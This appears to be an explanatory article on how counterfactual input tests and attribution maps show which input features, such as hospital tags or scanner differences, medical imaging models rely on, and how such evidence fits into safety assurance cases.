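# Counterfactual input tests and attribution maps as evidence of which features a model relies on

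## Why an assurance case needs to know which features a model uses

Counterfactual input tests and attribution maps are two techniques for finding out which features of its input a machine-learning model responds to. A feature here is any part or property of the input, from a single pixel or table column to an attribute a person could name, such as the presence of a hospital tag. In a counterfactual input test, an engineer compares the model's outputs on two inputs that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one feature. An attribution method gives each input feature a number for its part in a single prediction. For images, engineers usually draw these numbers as a heat map over the pixels, called a saliency map. Both techniques matter to people who must justify using a model where its mistakes can injure someone, because they often have to show that the model does not depend on something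 irrelevant to its task.

### Trained models and test scores

A trained model is a function f that takes an input x, such as the pixel values of a radiograph, and returns an output f(x), such as a probability for each of several diagnoses. Training adjusts the numbers in the function, called weights, step by step until the outputs agree well with the known answers, called labels, on a large set of examples. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, contrast this with conventional software for critical systems, where developers begin with written requirements and refine them at each stage of the work. With a trained model, developers choose the examples and the measure of success, and an optimisation procedure sets the weights. Nobody specifies which properties of the image f should respond to, and there are far too many weights (almost seven million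 in one chest X-ray model described below) for anyone to work this out by reading them.

Developers then measure how the model performs on test data, which they kept out of training. A good score shows that the model has not merely memorised its training examples. It shows much less about why the model succeeds, because test data usually come from the same hospitals and machines as the training data and contain the same accidental regularities. Delzer and Bender (2026) note in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that a model which exploits such a regularity can therefore keep its high score throughout selection and evaluation, and lose it only in a new environment.

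Bone age, an estimate of how mature a child's skeleton is, is a convenient example. *Automated bone age assessment in rare pediatric growth disorders* says doctors use it to diagnose growth disorders, follow puberty and guide treatment with growth hormone. Traditionally, a radiologist compares an X-ray of the left hand and wrist with a reference atlas. Trained models can now make the same estimate, and a 2017 competition did much to encourage their development. *Comparison of bone age assessment using manual Greulich and Pyle method* records that the organisers gave participants 14,236 hand radiographs from Stanford and the University of Colorado.

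Suppose one of the hospitals behind a data set of this kind marks its images with a tag of a few letters in a corner, and sees mostly young children. The tag then predicts a young skeleton, though it has nothing to do with bone growth. It is a spurious feature, meaning one that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on the task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, deliberately created this situation by pasting the tag "MGH" onto the hand radiographs of children before puberty. They add that no one can tell from the data alone whether a feature is spurious, so someone who knows the subject has to judge.

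A model can score well on a test set by relying on the tag. Suppose the test set holds 1,000 radiographs, 400 of children before puberty and 600 of older children, and the tag appears on 380 of the 400 and 30 of the 600. A model that predicts "before puberty" when the tag is present and "older" otherwise makes 20 + 30 = 50 mistakes, so its accuracy is 95%. A second model that uses only the bones makes 70 mistakes, so its accuracy is 93%. Choosing by test accuracy would therefore select the model that relies on the tag. At a hospital that uses no tags, that model would classify every child as older, and its accuracy would fall to 60% with the same mix of ages.

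However, a model trained on tagged data may not use the tag. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, distinguishes a spurious correlation, which is a property of the data, from shortcut learning, in which the model's predictions depend on the cue. The review also warns that even if a model's internal representation contains enough information to identify the scanner or the hospital, this does not show that the model's predictions depend on that information.

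### Documented cases in medicine

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH ones (1.2%). They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The network scored 0.931 on new images pooled from both institutions, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the NIH images alone. On images from a third source, in Indiana, it scored 0.815. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the X-rays, scored 0.861 on the pooled data.

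Those figures suggest that the network gained much of its pooled score by telling the hospitals apart, but the hospitals also differed in their patients and in how they assigned labels. Zech and colleagues therefore built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two sites. When pneumonia rates were equal at both sites, the model scored 0.739 on pooled test data and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. This is good evidence that the model used the difference between the hospitals.

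The study is weaker evidence about which parts of the image revealed the hospital. The researchers trained a second network to identify the hospital, and its heat maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the field of view. Retellings tend to merge the two networks. For example, Delzer and Bender write that the pneumonia model based its predictions on hospital-specific markers. Yet in the NIH images that Zech and colleagues sampled, an average of about 36 of 49 image regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The pneumonia model could therefore have identified the hospital from most parts of the image, with or without the token.

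A year later, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, reported a model that detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. From the same kind of image features they could also identify the scanner model perfectly. To find out whether the fracture model drew on such things, they left the images alone and changed the composition of the test set, choosing patients without fractures who resembled those with fractures:

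| Test set | AUC |
|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Also matched on body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| Also matched on hospital variables such as scanner, department and order priority | 0.52 |

The last figure is indistinguishable from chance. An engineer who had stopped after balancing age and sex would have judged the model sound, so the test can expose only the variables that somebody thought to record and balance. It also cannot show which of several variables balanced together the model relied on. The final step balanced the scanner with more than a dozen other variables, so the study does not prove that the model relied on scanner type, although Adebayo and colleagues cite it as proof. The model's design probably increased its reliance on these variables, since it worked from ten summary numbers per image and the scanner was the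 best single predictor of eight of them. A fracture model from Adelaide, which first cropped each image to the hip joint, kept its AUC of 0.99 after the same balancing, although Badgeley and colleagues had fewer recorded variables to match on for that model.

Newer equipment has not removed the problem. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) studied a young technique that maps blood and oxygen in tissue with laser pulses and ultrasound. Even after the researchers corrected visible artefacts, a network could tell which of two machines of the same commercial model had produced an image, with an AUC of 1.0 on whole images and 0.98 on patches three millimetres square. The corrected images gave no visible sign of the difference. The researchers then trained classifiers for peripheral artery disease while controlling how strongly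 machine and diagnosis were linked. Classifiers trained on data with a moderate link did well only on test data with a link at least as strong in the same direction, and got steadily worse as the link weakened or reversed. Classifiers trained on data without a link had stable performance. Because the researchers set the strength of the link themselves, the experiment does not establish how often clinical data contain one.

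### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers who build aircraft software or medical equipment commonly set out their reasons for trusting it in an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual form, often drawn as a diagram so that others can review it. The argument starts with a top-level claim, which for the bone-age model might be "this model is safe to assist radiologists in estimating bone age at hospitals A and B". It breaks that claim into narrower ones, such as claims about the quality of the training data, the model's accuracy and the way radiologists see its output, until a piece of evidence, such as a test result or a hazard analysis, can support each one directly.

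For conventional software, many of the narrow claims in an assurance case are that the program meets a written requirement. Jia and colleagues see the main difficulty with trained models as the frequent lack of a clear specification to check them against. For example, no one can specify in pixels what a child's hand looks like before puberty. Developers commonly use accuracy and human performance as standards instead, but human performance varies between clinicians and from day to day.

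A claim about accuracy is comparatively easy to support. The engineer collects radiographs from the intended hospitals, has specialists label them and counts the model's errors. If the model gets 93% of 1,000 independent images right, the margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points for patients like those in the sample, and more images would narrow it. Because accuracy is an average, the claim can be true even though the model fails on some patients.

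Counting errors cannot test the claim "the output does not depend on the hospital tag", because no data set has labels that record what the model used. The claim compares the model's output on a radiograph with the output it would have given had the tag been absent, and a version of the radiograph without the tag normally does not exist. If the tag and the diagnosis go together throughout the data, more data of the same sort will not help, because a model that relies on the tag will give the same answers as one that relies on the bones. Testing at an outside hospital breaks this link, and a sharp fall in accuracy there is a warning. But the fall can have other causes, such as different patients or labelling habits, and accuracy may hold steady only because the outside hospital shares the shortcut. Zech and colleagues give the example of portable scanners, which many hospitals use for their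 sickest patients. A model that exploited them might generalise well and still be of little clinical use.

The claim also has to state its scope. An engineer can test whether a model depends on a tag once someone has mentioned tags. But there is no finite list of features to check for the claim that "the output depends on nothing irrelevant". The people who pooled the photoacoustic images, for example, could hardly have known to check for the noise of individual sensors without first studying the machines.

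### Two kinds of evidence

An engineer could use a paired-image test to show whether the bone-age model relies on the tag. She would take radiographs that carry the tag, paint it out in a copy of each, and record how often and how much the model's estimate changes between the two versions. She could also paste the tag onto radiographs that lack it. Alternatively, she could use heat maps, which score each pixel of a radiograph by its contribution to the prediction, and check whether the corner with the tag scores highly.

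Researchers have used both counterfactual input tests and attribution maps on real medical models, with results that look persuasive at first sight. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to add one disease at a time to chest X-rays without findings, and published models then gave higher scores for other diseases too. Some of that rise may have been correct, because radiologists who inspected the edited images often saw an enlarged heart that was not part of the instruction. Bender and colleagues drew attribution maps for their artery-disease classifiers. As the link between machine and diagnosis grew stronger, the highlighted areas shifted from the tissue towards the regions where the researchers already knew machine noise was most visible.

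Researchers disagree about how much an assurance case can rely on such evidence. Jia and colleagues built a safety argument for a model that advises on taking patients off mechanical ventilation, and used explanation methods, including feature scores, to supply part of the evidence. They concluded that these methods are valuable but cannot assure safety alone. Adebayo and colleagues found that the explanation methods they tested were ineffective at exposing a spurious feature when the user did not already know which one to look for. An engineer who has both a paired-image test and a heat map therefore has to ask which of them supports the claim that the bone-age model does not depend on the tag, and under what conditions.

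## What it means for a model to rely on a feature

The claim that the bone-age model "does not depend on the hospital tag" can't be tested yet, because "depend" has several senses and the claim could be true in one and false in another. A model relies on a feature when its output depends on that feature for particular inputs and a particular kind of change. The word "relies" is ambiguous unless both the inputs and the change are specified.

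### Reliance as the effect of a change

This way of defining reliance follows a philosophical account of causes as things one could use to change their effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates the main difficulty with a barometer. Air pressure influences both the barometer reading and the weather, so the reading predicts storms, but an experimenter who moves the dial by hand does not cause one. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward therefore define causation through interventions. An intervention on X is a change to X that can alter Y only by way of X. Woodward's version has four conditions:

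- The intervention alone sets the value of X.
- It does not affect Y by a route that bypasses X.
- Nothing that affects Y by another route brings the intervention about.
- It leaves the other causes of Y as they were.

A drug trial breaks the second condition if patients recover because taking a pill reassures them, whatever the pill contains.

A difference in the model's average output between tagged and untagged radiographs doesn't show that the model relies on the tag. The hospital that prints the tag also sees younger children, so the averages will differ even if the model uses only the bones. Painting out the tag on a single radiograph tests whether the tag itself affects the output. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) observe in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that such a test needs very little causal knowledge, because a program's inputs cause its output, whatever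 the causal relations in the outside world. The engineer can also run the model on the same image with and without the tag, keeping every other pixel identical, whereas a doctor cannot observe the same patient both treated and untreated under identical conditions.

Let x be an input, and let x′ be the same input after a stated change to one feature. The effect of the change at x is

Δ(x) = f(x′) − f(x).

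The model relies on the feature at x, under that change, if Δ(x) is not zero. It relies on the feature over a set of inputs if Δ(x) is not zero for at least one of them. Woodward similarly defines a causal effect by comparing two values of the cause while holding background circumstances fixed.

### One input or many, small changes or large

Describing reliance over a set of inputs requires a summary, and different summaries can give different impressions. If removing the tag changes the predicted class on 10 of 1,000 radiographs, the average rate of change is only 1%, but the tag decided the result for those 10 children, who may all have the same rare growth disorder. The strictest summary is the largest effect over all inputs. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) use it in *Null importance* to define a feature as globally irrelevant if any two inputs that differ only in that feature, however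 unusual, give the same output.

The measured response also depends on the size of the change. Let t be the contrast of the tag, from 0 (invisible) to 1 (fully printed), and suppose a model returns 0.9 when t is at least 0.5 and 0.2 otherwise. At t = 1, fading the tag slightly has no effect, and the derivative of the output with respect to t (its rate of change for tiny changes in t) is zero. Removing the tag lowers the output from 0.9 to 0.2. An engineer who faded the tag slightly could therefore truthfully report no response, while one who removed it could report a very large response.

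Raskutti and colleagues distinguish global irrelevance from two weaker kinds. A feature is locally irrelevant at x if changing it has no effect anywhere in some small region around x. It is pointwise irrelevant if the derivative at x is zero. For smooth functions, global irrelevance implies local irrelevance, which implies pointwise irrelevance, but the reverse implications do not hold. For example, the derivative of f(t) = t² is zero at t = 0, but any change to t from 0 alters the output. A zero gradient is therefore the weakest of the three grounds for calling a feature irrelevant.

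### Change in output and change in accuracy

Some analysts measure reliance by how much worse the model performs without the information in a feature. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, give the standard form of this idea. They start from the model's loss, a number that measures its errors, such as the share of wrong answers. The quantity e_orig is the expected loss on ordinary data. To obtain e_switch, they replace the feature's value in each example with the value from another example chosen at random, and leave the label and everything else alone. Model reliance is the ratio

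MR(f) = e_switch(f) / e_orig(f).

A value of 1 means no reliance, and a value of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss.

In the test set from the previous section, 41% of the radiographs have a tag and 40% show children before puberty. The model that reads only the tag is wrong on 5% of the radiographs. After the switch, every radiograph has a tag with probability 0.41, whatever the child's age, so the model's expected error is 0.4 × 0.59 + 0.6 × 0.41 = 48.2%. Its reliance on the tag is 48.2/5, or about 9.6. The model that uses only the bones has a reliance on the tag of exactly 1.

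Retraining gives a very different number. Suppose the developers delete the tags from the training data and train again. The resulting bones-only model is wrong on 7% of the test set. The error has risen by a factor of only 1.4, so the tag looks unimportant. Fisher and colleagues call this quantity algorithm reliance. It compares two models to measure how much the training procedure needs the feature to reach a good score, not how much the model in use depends on it. In the same paper, they stress that many models can predict about equally well while relying on different features. Evidence about one trained model therefore does not carry over to its successor, even one trained on the same data that scores just as well.

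Loss cannot change unless some output changes, so a model that relies on a feature for its accuracy also relies on it for its output, but the reverse need not hold. If removing the tag changes 30 answers, 15 from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same although 30 children receive a different result. Fisher and colleagues mention an alternative by Datta and colleagues, who measure how much predictions change regardless of any effect on loss. This measure better fits the claim that the output does not depend on the tag.

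The accuracy measure also depends heavily on the test data. If every radiograph in the test set has a tag, the switch replaces one tag with another, and the ratio is 1 even for a model that uses only the tag. The ratio also hides the original error rate, since a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% gives the same value as a rise from 20% to 40%. Fisher and colleagues allow a version that subtracts e_orig from e_switch instead of dividing. This difference is usually more informative for a safety argument because it measures the extra errors.

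### Two analysts and one model

A dispute over image classifiers shows how much it can matter which sense of "rely" is meant. Geirhos and colleagues made images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with the texture of a clock. Convolutional neural networks, then the usual design for image models, tended to name the object that supplied the texture, whereas people tended to name the one that supplied the shape. Many researchers concluded that the networks rely on texture.

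In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed one kind of information at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. ResNet50, a standard network, kept 80% of its accuracy after a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when the researchers cut each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall outline. With a 6 × 6 grid, which also breaks up the shapes of parts, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The researchers concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape.

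Both findings can be true of the same model. For example, a classifier might add three points to the class indicated by texture and two to the class indicated by shape, then choose the class with the most points. When the cues conflict, it always follows texture. On ordinary photographs, where both cues indicate the right class, removing texture doesn't reduce accuracy because the points from shape are enough.

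Burgert and colleagues also criticise the design of the original experiment because the texture in the hybrid images carried some colour and local shape and filled the background as well as the object. Their own comparison is uneven too, because by their measurements the texture filter left about half of the texture, whereas the 6 × 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape information. That difference may explain some of the gap between 80% and 28%.

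### The tag and the hospital

The claim that a model relies on the tag is about its input, while the claim that it relies on the hospital is about the world. Janzing and colleagues formally separate an object's true properties from the input values the program receives. The two normally match, but an engineer can change the input without changing the object, for example by painting out the tag.

Changing the hospital alters much more than the tag. If the same child went to hospital B, a different scanner would produce the radiograph, a different technician would position the hand, and the tag would be missing. If an engineer instead compares existing images from the two hospitals, the patients also differ. A model can therefore respond to the hospital without using the tag, as the pneumonia model that Zech and colleagues trained could have done.

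The effects of a move can also cancel out. Suppose losing the tag lowers the model's score by 0.2 and the new scanner's higher contrast raises it by 0.2. The score stays the same when the child changes hospital, although the model relies on both the tag and the contrast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a total cause, which makes a difference overall, from a direct cause, which makes a difference when the other variables are held fixed. Here the hospital has no total effect on the score, but the tag has a direct effect.

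Whether a model relies on a feature can be unclear even when the feature is not among its inputs. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, trained a model on survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years. Its inputs included age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but they deliberately left out body mass index. Changing a person's recorded body mass index therefore cannot change the model's output. Yet the model's predictions vary with body mass index across the population, largely because waist circumference does, and one attribution method gave body mass index some of the credit. Chen and colleagues think giving it no credit is legitimate for people who want to know how a particular model works, and giving it some is legitimate for people who want to learn about the data.

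A model can treat two hospitals alike in several senses. Raskutti and colleagues show that fairness researchers face the same choice with protected attributes such as race or sex. Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in each group. It would be the wrong standard here, because a good bone-age model should give lower estimates at a hospital with younger patients. Equalized odds requires predictions to have the same distribution among people with the same true outcome. A model that used only the bones could fail this standard if one hospital's images were blurrier. Counterfactual fairness requires that changing the attribute make no difference to the prediction. This comes closest to what an assurance case needs, but it is the hardest to check because, although the engineer can run the model on an edited radiograph, she cannot observe the radiograph that hospital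 B would have taken of the same child at the same moment.

### Redundant features

Some simple functions are hard cases for any definition of reliance. Suppose a hospital prints its tag in two corners, with a = 1 if the left tag is present and b = 1 if the right one is, and the model's output is

f(a, b) = min(a + b, 1).

The output is 1 if either tag is present and 0 if neither is. On a radiograph with both tags, removing just one leaves the output at 1, while removing both lowers it to 0. An engineer who tests one tag at a time would record no reliance on either, even though the tags alone determine the output.

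Philosophers call this overdetermination. It has long been a problem for the natural test of causation, which counts something as a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist who works on definitions of causation, discusses a related example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's arrives first. Her rock shatters the bottle, but Billy's would have shattered it if she hadn't thrown. According to Hitchcock's *Pearl on Actual Causation* (2021), Pearl proposed three related definitions to deal with such cases, two of them with Halpern, who has since published another. Philosophers have not settled on one account.

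An engineer can test both tags without deciding which was the real cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how geneticists inactivate a backup gene before varying the gene of interest. Similarly, the engineer can remove the right tag and then test the left. She can also remove both together. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so in practice she has to choose the groups that plausibly carry the same information.

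It also matters whether a test adds or removes a feature. Pasting one tag onto an untagged radiograph raises the output from 0 to 1, while removing one tag from a doubly tagged radiograph doesn't change the output. If all the hospital's images have either both tags or neither, an engineer who only removes single tags will miss the reliance that adding a tag would reveal.

### Interacting features

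Now let a and b each be 0 or 1, and let the model return 1 when exactly one of them is 1. This function is called exclusive-or. Changing a always changes the output by a full point, but the direction depends on b:

| Value of b | Output when a = 0 | Output when a = 1 | Effect of changing a from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

If b is equally often 0 and 1, the average effect of adding a is zero, even though the model relies on a for every input. The average absolute effect is 1. Engineers should therefore average absolute changes, or count how many decisions change.

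A search for correlations fails on the same function. Raskutti and colleagues use it to show that an outcome can be statistically independent of one feature alone but depend on it once the other is known. If a and b are independent coin flips, the output is 1 half the time whether a is 0 or 1, so comparing tagged with untagged images shows no difference. If the true labels follow the same rule, the model makes no errors, so e_orig is zero and the accuracy ratio is undefined. The difference version still works, because scrambling a makes the model wrong half the time, which raises the error by 0.5.

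### Copied features

Janzing and colleagues consider the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ when the two features are always equal in the data. By the functional definition, f relies only on x₁, because changing x₁ changes the output and changing x₂ never does. In the data, however, each feature predicts the output perfectly and adds nothing once the other is known. Both features would therefore be irrelevant under a criterion based on the extra information a feature provides, even though the output is x₁.

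Raskutti and colleagues prove that this kind of statistical irrelevance and functional irrelevance coincide under certain conditions. The output must be a fixed function of the inputs, as it is for a deterministic model. The function must also be reasonably smooth, and the other features must not determine the feature in question, as they do when one of them is a copy of it.

When features are copies, the answer also depends on which inputs the test allows. Separating x₁ from x₂ requires an off-distribution input, one unlike those the model was trained on or will receive in use. Some researchers object to judging a model by its behaviour on such inputs, since training did nothing to make that behaviour sensible. Fisher and colleagues offer a conditional version of their measure that avoids these inputs by switching a feature's value only between examples that match on all other features.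 With an exact copy, the matching examples always have the same value, so the switch changes nothing and the measure shows no reliance on either feature.

The objection is reasonable if the two features will always have the same value. The functions x₁, x₂ and (x₁ + x₂)/2 then give identical outputs on every input that occurs, so the difference between them harms no one. The objection is weaker if the features could later differ. If x₁ and x₂ are tags in opposite corners of a radiograph and a new printer omits one of them, radiographs with a single tag, which never occurred before, become ordinary, and the three models give different outputs on them. An engineer who restricts a claim to realistic inputs therefore needs a reason to think that the features will stay equal for as long as the model is in use.

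### The form of a testable claim

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who study the internal workings of language models should state exactly which quantity they are estimating and which interventions their claim covers. Evidence of correlation, they note, does not justify a claim about what an intervention would do. The same discipline suits an assurance case. A claim that a model does not rely on a feature has to name the feature, the set of inputs, the kind of change and the permitted effect. For the bone-age model, the four parts could be as follows:

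| Part | Too vague to test | Testable |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | the hospital | the printed tag, in every place it appears |
| Set of inputs | hand X-rays | left-hand radiographs taken at hospitals A and B on the scanners now in use |
| Kind of change | without the tag | removing all tags from tagged images, and adding one to untagged images |
| Permitted effect | no dependence | the predicted class changes on fewer than 1 radiograph in 200 |

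The permitted effect should rarely be zero, because editing an image nearly always shifts a neural network's output slightly, and no sample can prove that a change never matters. People who understand the clinical consequences have to choose the limit, and they should choose it before the test.

If the engineer edits 1,000 radiographs drawn at random from the stated set and the predicted class never changes, she can be 95% confident that the true rate of change is below about 0.3%, which is within the 0.5% limit. Two changed predictions would raise that bound to about 0.63%, too high to support the claim. She should run this calculation separately for removing tags and for adding them, because a model can respond to one and not the other. If hospital B later buys a new scanner, images from it fall outside the stated set, and she has to repeat the test.

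## How counterfactual input tests work and where they mislead

Once a claim specifies the feature, the inputs, the kind of change and the permitted effect, an engineer can test it directly by editing inputs and comparing the model's outputs. Most problems with these tests arise because an edit may change more than the feature.

### A worked test of the hospital tag

Someone first has to suspect the tag. Ordinary data can help, as *UNMASK* (2026) shows for text classifiers. The method uses real examples that contain a surface cue but whose correct label is not the one that usually goes with it. If the classifier predicts the usual label more often on those examples than on examples without the cue, the cue goes forward to a counterfactual test. For the bone-age model, the matching examples are tagged radiographs of older children, because a model that relies on the tag will call many of them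 "before puberty". This screen needs no editing, but it compares different patients, so it can only suggest what to test, and it will miss a feature if something else hides its effect.

Suppose the model returns the probability that a radiograph shows a child before puberty, and predicts "before puberty" when that probability is above 0.5. The numbers in this example are invented. The claim is that the tag changes the predicted class on fewer than 1 radiograph in 200 at hospitals A and B.

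The engineer draws 1,000 tagged radiographs at random from the two hospitals. In a copy of each, she fills the area of the tag with the dark background around it and leaves every other pixel alone. She also draws 1,000 untagged radiographs and pastes a tag onto a copy of each, in the place where the hospital normally prints it. She makes these edits before the software crops the image and corrects its brightness, because a real tag would go through those steps too. Then she runs the same unchanged model on every original and every copy. Four of the tagged radiographs might give these results:

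| Radiograph | Probability with tag | Probability without tag | Change | Does the class change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.90 | −0.03 | No |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.41 | −0.21 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.05 | −0.07 | No |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.33 | +0.03 | No |

The average change is −0.07, and the average absolute change is 0.085. The claim is about predicted classes, so the engineer counts class changes, and here there is one. Over the full samples, removing the tag changes the class on 31 of 1,000 radiographs, and adding it changes the class on 18 of 1,000. The claimed rate is fewer than 5 in 1,000. Even allowing for chance, both true rates are above 1%, so the claim fails, provided the edits were clean.

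She should also check whether the changes occur mostly in one group, such as children aged 10 to 12, whose results are hardest to interpret.

### Counterfactual explanations, occlusion and permutation

Several other procedures also change inputs and observe the output, so they are easily mistaken for counterfactual input tests. One is the counterfactual explanation, which starts from a decision and searches for the smallest change to the input that would flip it. For images, *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines this as a perceptible, meaningful but minimal alteration that moves the classifier from its original prediction to a chosen one. In a counterfactual input test, the engineer chooses the change beforehand and records its effect on the output, even if there is none.

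A counterfactual explanation can omit the tag even when the model relies on it. For a child near the decision boundary, the smallest change that flips the prediction may be a slight difference in the bones' growth plates, although removing the tag would flip it as well. Some methods avoid features like the tag on purpose. Qiao and colleagues accept that a classifier may rely on spurious factors, but their method penalises changes to those factors because they want explanations that correspond to meaningful changes in the world. This suits a user who wants to know what would have to be different for another result, but it would hide the reliance on spurious factors that a safety engineer is looking for.

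Without such a penalty, the search is close to an adversarial attack, which also looks for a small change that flips a prediction. On ordinary models, attacks often find noise that people cannot see. Explanations are still useful for suggesting features because comparing the altered image with the original can uncover ones the model relies on, as Delzer and Bender note.

Occlusion covers one region of an image at a time, often with a grey square, and scores each region by how the output changes. If a square covers half of the tag and part of the thumb, its score mixes the effects of both, and the square is itself a new object in the image. Filling the exact outline of the tag with matching background is a careful form of occlusion, but no form of occlusion can add a tag to a radiograph that lacks one.

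Fisher and colleagues measure model reliance by permuting a column, which randomly switches its values among the inputs. In the test set where 41% of radiographs have a tag, this leaves 52% of inputs unchanged on average (0.41² + 0.59²). The method usually gives one number for the whole data set, which does not identify the children whose predictions changed.

### Ways of making the pair

In a table of patient records, the engineer can change exactly one cell, but the values in different columns are often related. Changing a child's recorded age from 6 to 16 while leaving the height at 115 centimetres produces a record that the model will almost never receive in practice.

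To change an object with a clear outline, such as a tag, a tester can copy, paste or paint. To change scenery, she can cut out the main object and put it on a different background. A simulator gives cleaner control because she can change one setting and redraw the picture. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) used computer-drawn scenes in which wall colour, floor colour, object colour and object shape can each change alone. The classifiers had to name the object's shape, but wall colour was correlated with shape in the training images. Across 52 stages of training, a score comparing each classifier's response to the wall with its response to the shape correlated at 0.94 with the accuracy it lost when the link between wall and shape reversed. Responses to single changes therefore predicted this failure well. However, results from simulated pictures carry over to a model that reads camera images or radiographs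 only if the model treats both kinds of picture alike.

Some features can't be changed by editing a single region of the image. For example, the beam for a chest X-ray can enter the patient from the front or the back, and the choice affects the whole image, including the apparent size of the heart. To show the same patient in the other view, the engineer needs a generative model, which produces new images after training on many real ones. A common type of generative editor infers the details particular to this patient, then draws a new image from those details and the changed attribute.

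### Three experiments

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, used background swaps to study how much image classifiers rely on scenery. They took photographs in nine classes, such as dog, bird and fish, from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They used software to cut out the main object in each photograph and removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. They then pasted each object onto a background from another photograph of the same class, and onto one from a class chosen at random. The table gives the accuracy of one network design, ResNet-50, after training on all of ImageNet and after training on the nine classes alone.

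| Test images | Trained on all of ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Difference between the two kinds of background | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The two networks are equally accurate on the original photographs, and both lose about 20 points on the random backgrounds. The middle row shows that cutting and pasting alone lowers the first network's accuracy by 14 points and the second's by only 6. With that effect removed, the second network is more than twice as dependent on the class of the background, a difference that comparing only the originals with the random backgrounds would miss. The averages also leave out the worst cases, since for 87.5% of the objects the researchers could find some background that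 made the classifier name the background's class.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many groups trained models to detect the disease from chest X-rays by combining positive images from one source with negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, did the same with 408 positive radiographs from scientific publications and websites and 112,120 negative ones from the NIH. The models lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from other sources. Attribution maps often highlighted the markers that label the patient's left or right side, and these markers differed in style between the two training sources. The researchers therefore swapped the markers between a positive and a negative radiograph.

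They measured the effect in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of disease. The swap raised the negative image's log odds by 13.85, multiplying the odds by about a million, and lowered the positive image's log odds by 5.63, dividing the odds by about 280. For comparison, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. None lowered the positive image's output as much, and only four raised the negative image's output more. In another test, they moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where shoulders tend to appear in the positive images, and the log odds rose by 6.57. These results are strong evidence that the model relied on the markers and the patient's position in those images. But the marker figures come from a single pair of radiographs, so they do not show how often a marker decides the result.

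Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) measured such a rate with a generative editor in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*. They trained classifiers to detect effusion, which is fluid around the lungs, on ten training sets in which the direction of the X-ray beam predicted effusion to different degrees. In the least biased set, 9.9% of images taken from the front and 17.9% of those taken from the back showed effusion, compared with 0.6% and 81.0% in the most biased set. The researchers then used the editor to turn every test image into the other view and counted how often the classifier changed its answer.

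The rate rose from 11% for the least biased classifiers to 47% for the most biased, while the AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84 because the test images had the bias too. Separate runs at three of the bias levels gave rates of 7%, 25% and 59%, so the upward trend is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

### Edits that change more than one feature

The experiment on views also shows the main weakness of generative editing. Separate classifiers rated the edited image as having the same effusion status as the original in only about 73% of cases. Errors by these classifiers (AUCs 0.81 and 0.86) account for part of the shortfall. But the editor probably added or removed fluid in some images, and a good classifier should change its answer when that happens. Such changes could explain much of the 11% rate for the least biased classifiers. They don't explain the rise to 47% well,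 because the same editor made the images for all ten bias levels.

The X-rays that Cooke and colleagues edited have a similar problem. Enlarged hearts appeared in 92% of cases when the researchers asked for fluid within the lungs, and in 35–50% when they asked for the other diseases. The researchers considered the 92% medically reasonable, since a failing heart usually causes the fluid. Even so, a test with these images cannot separate reliance on the fluid from reliance on heart size.

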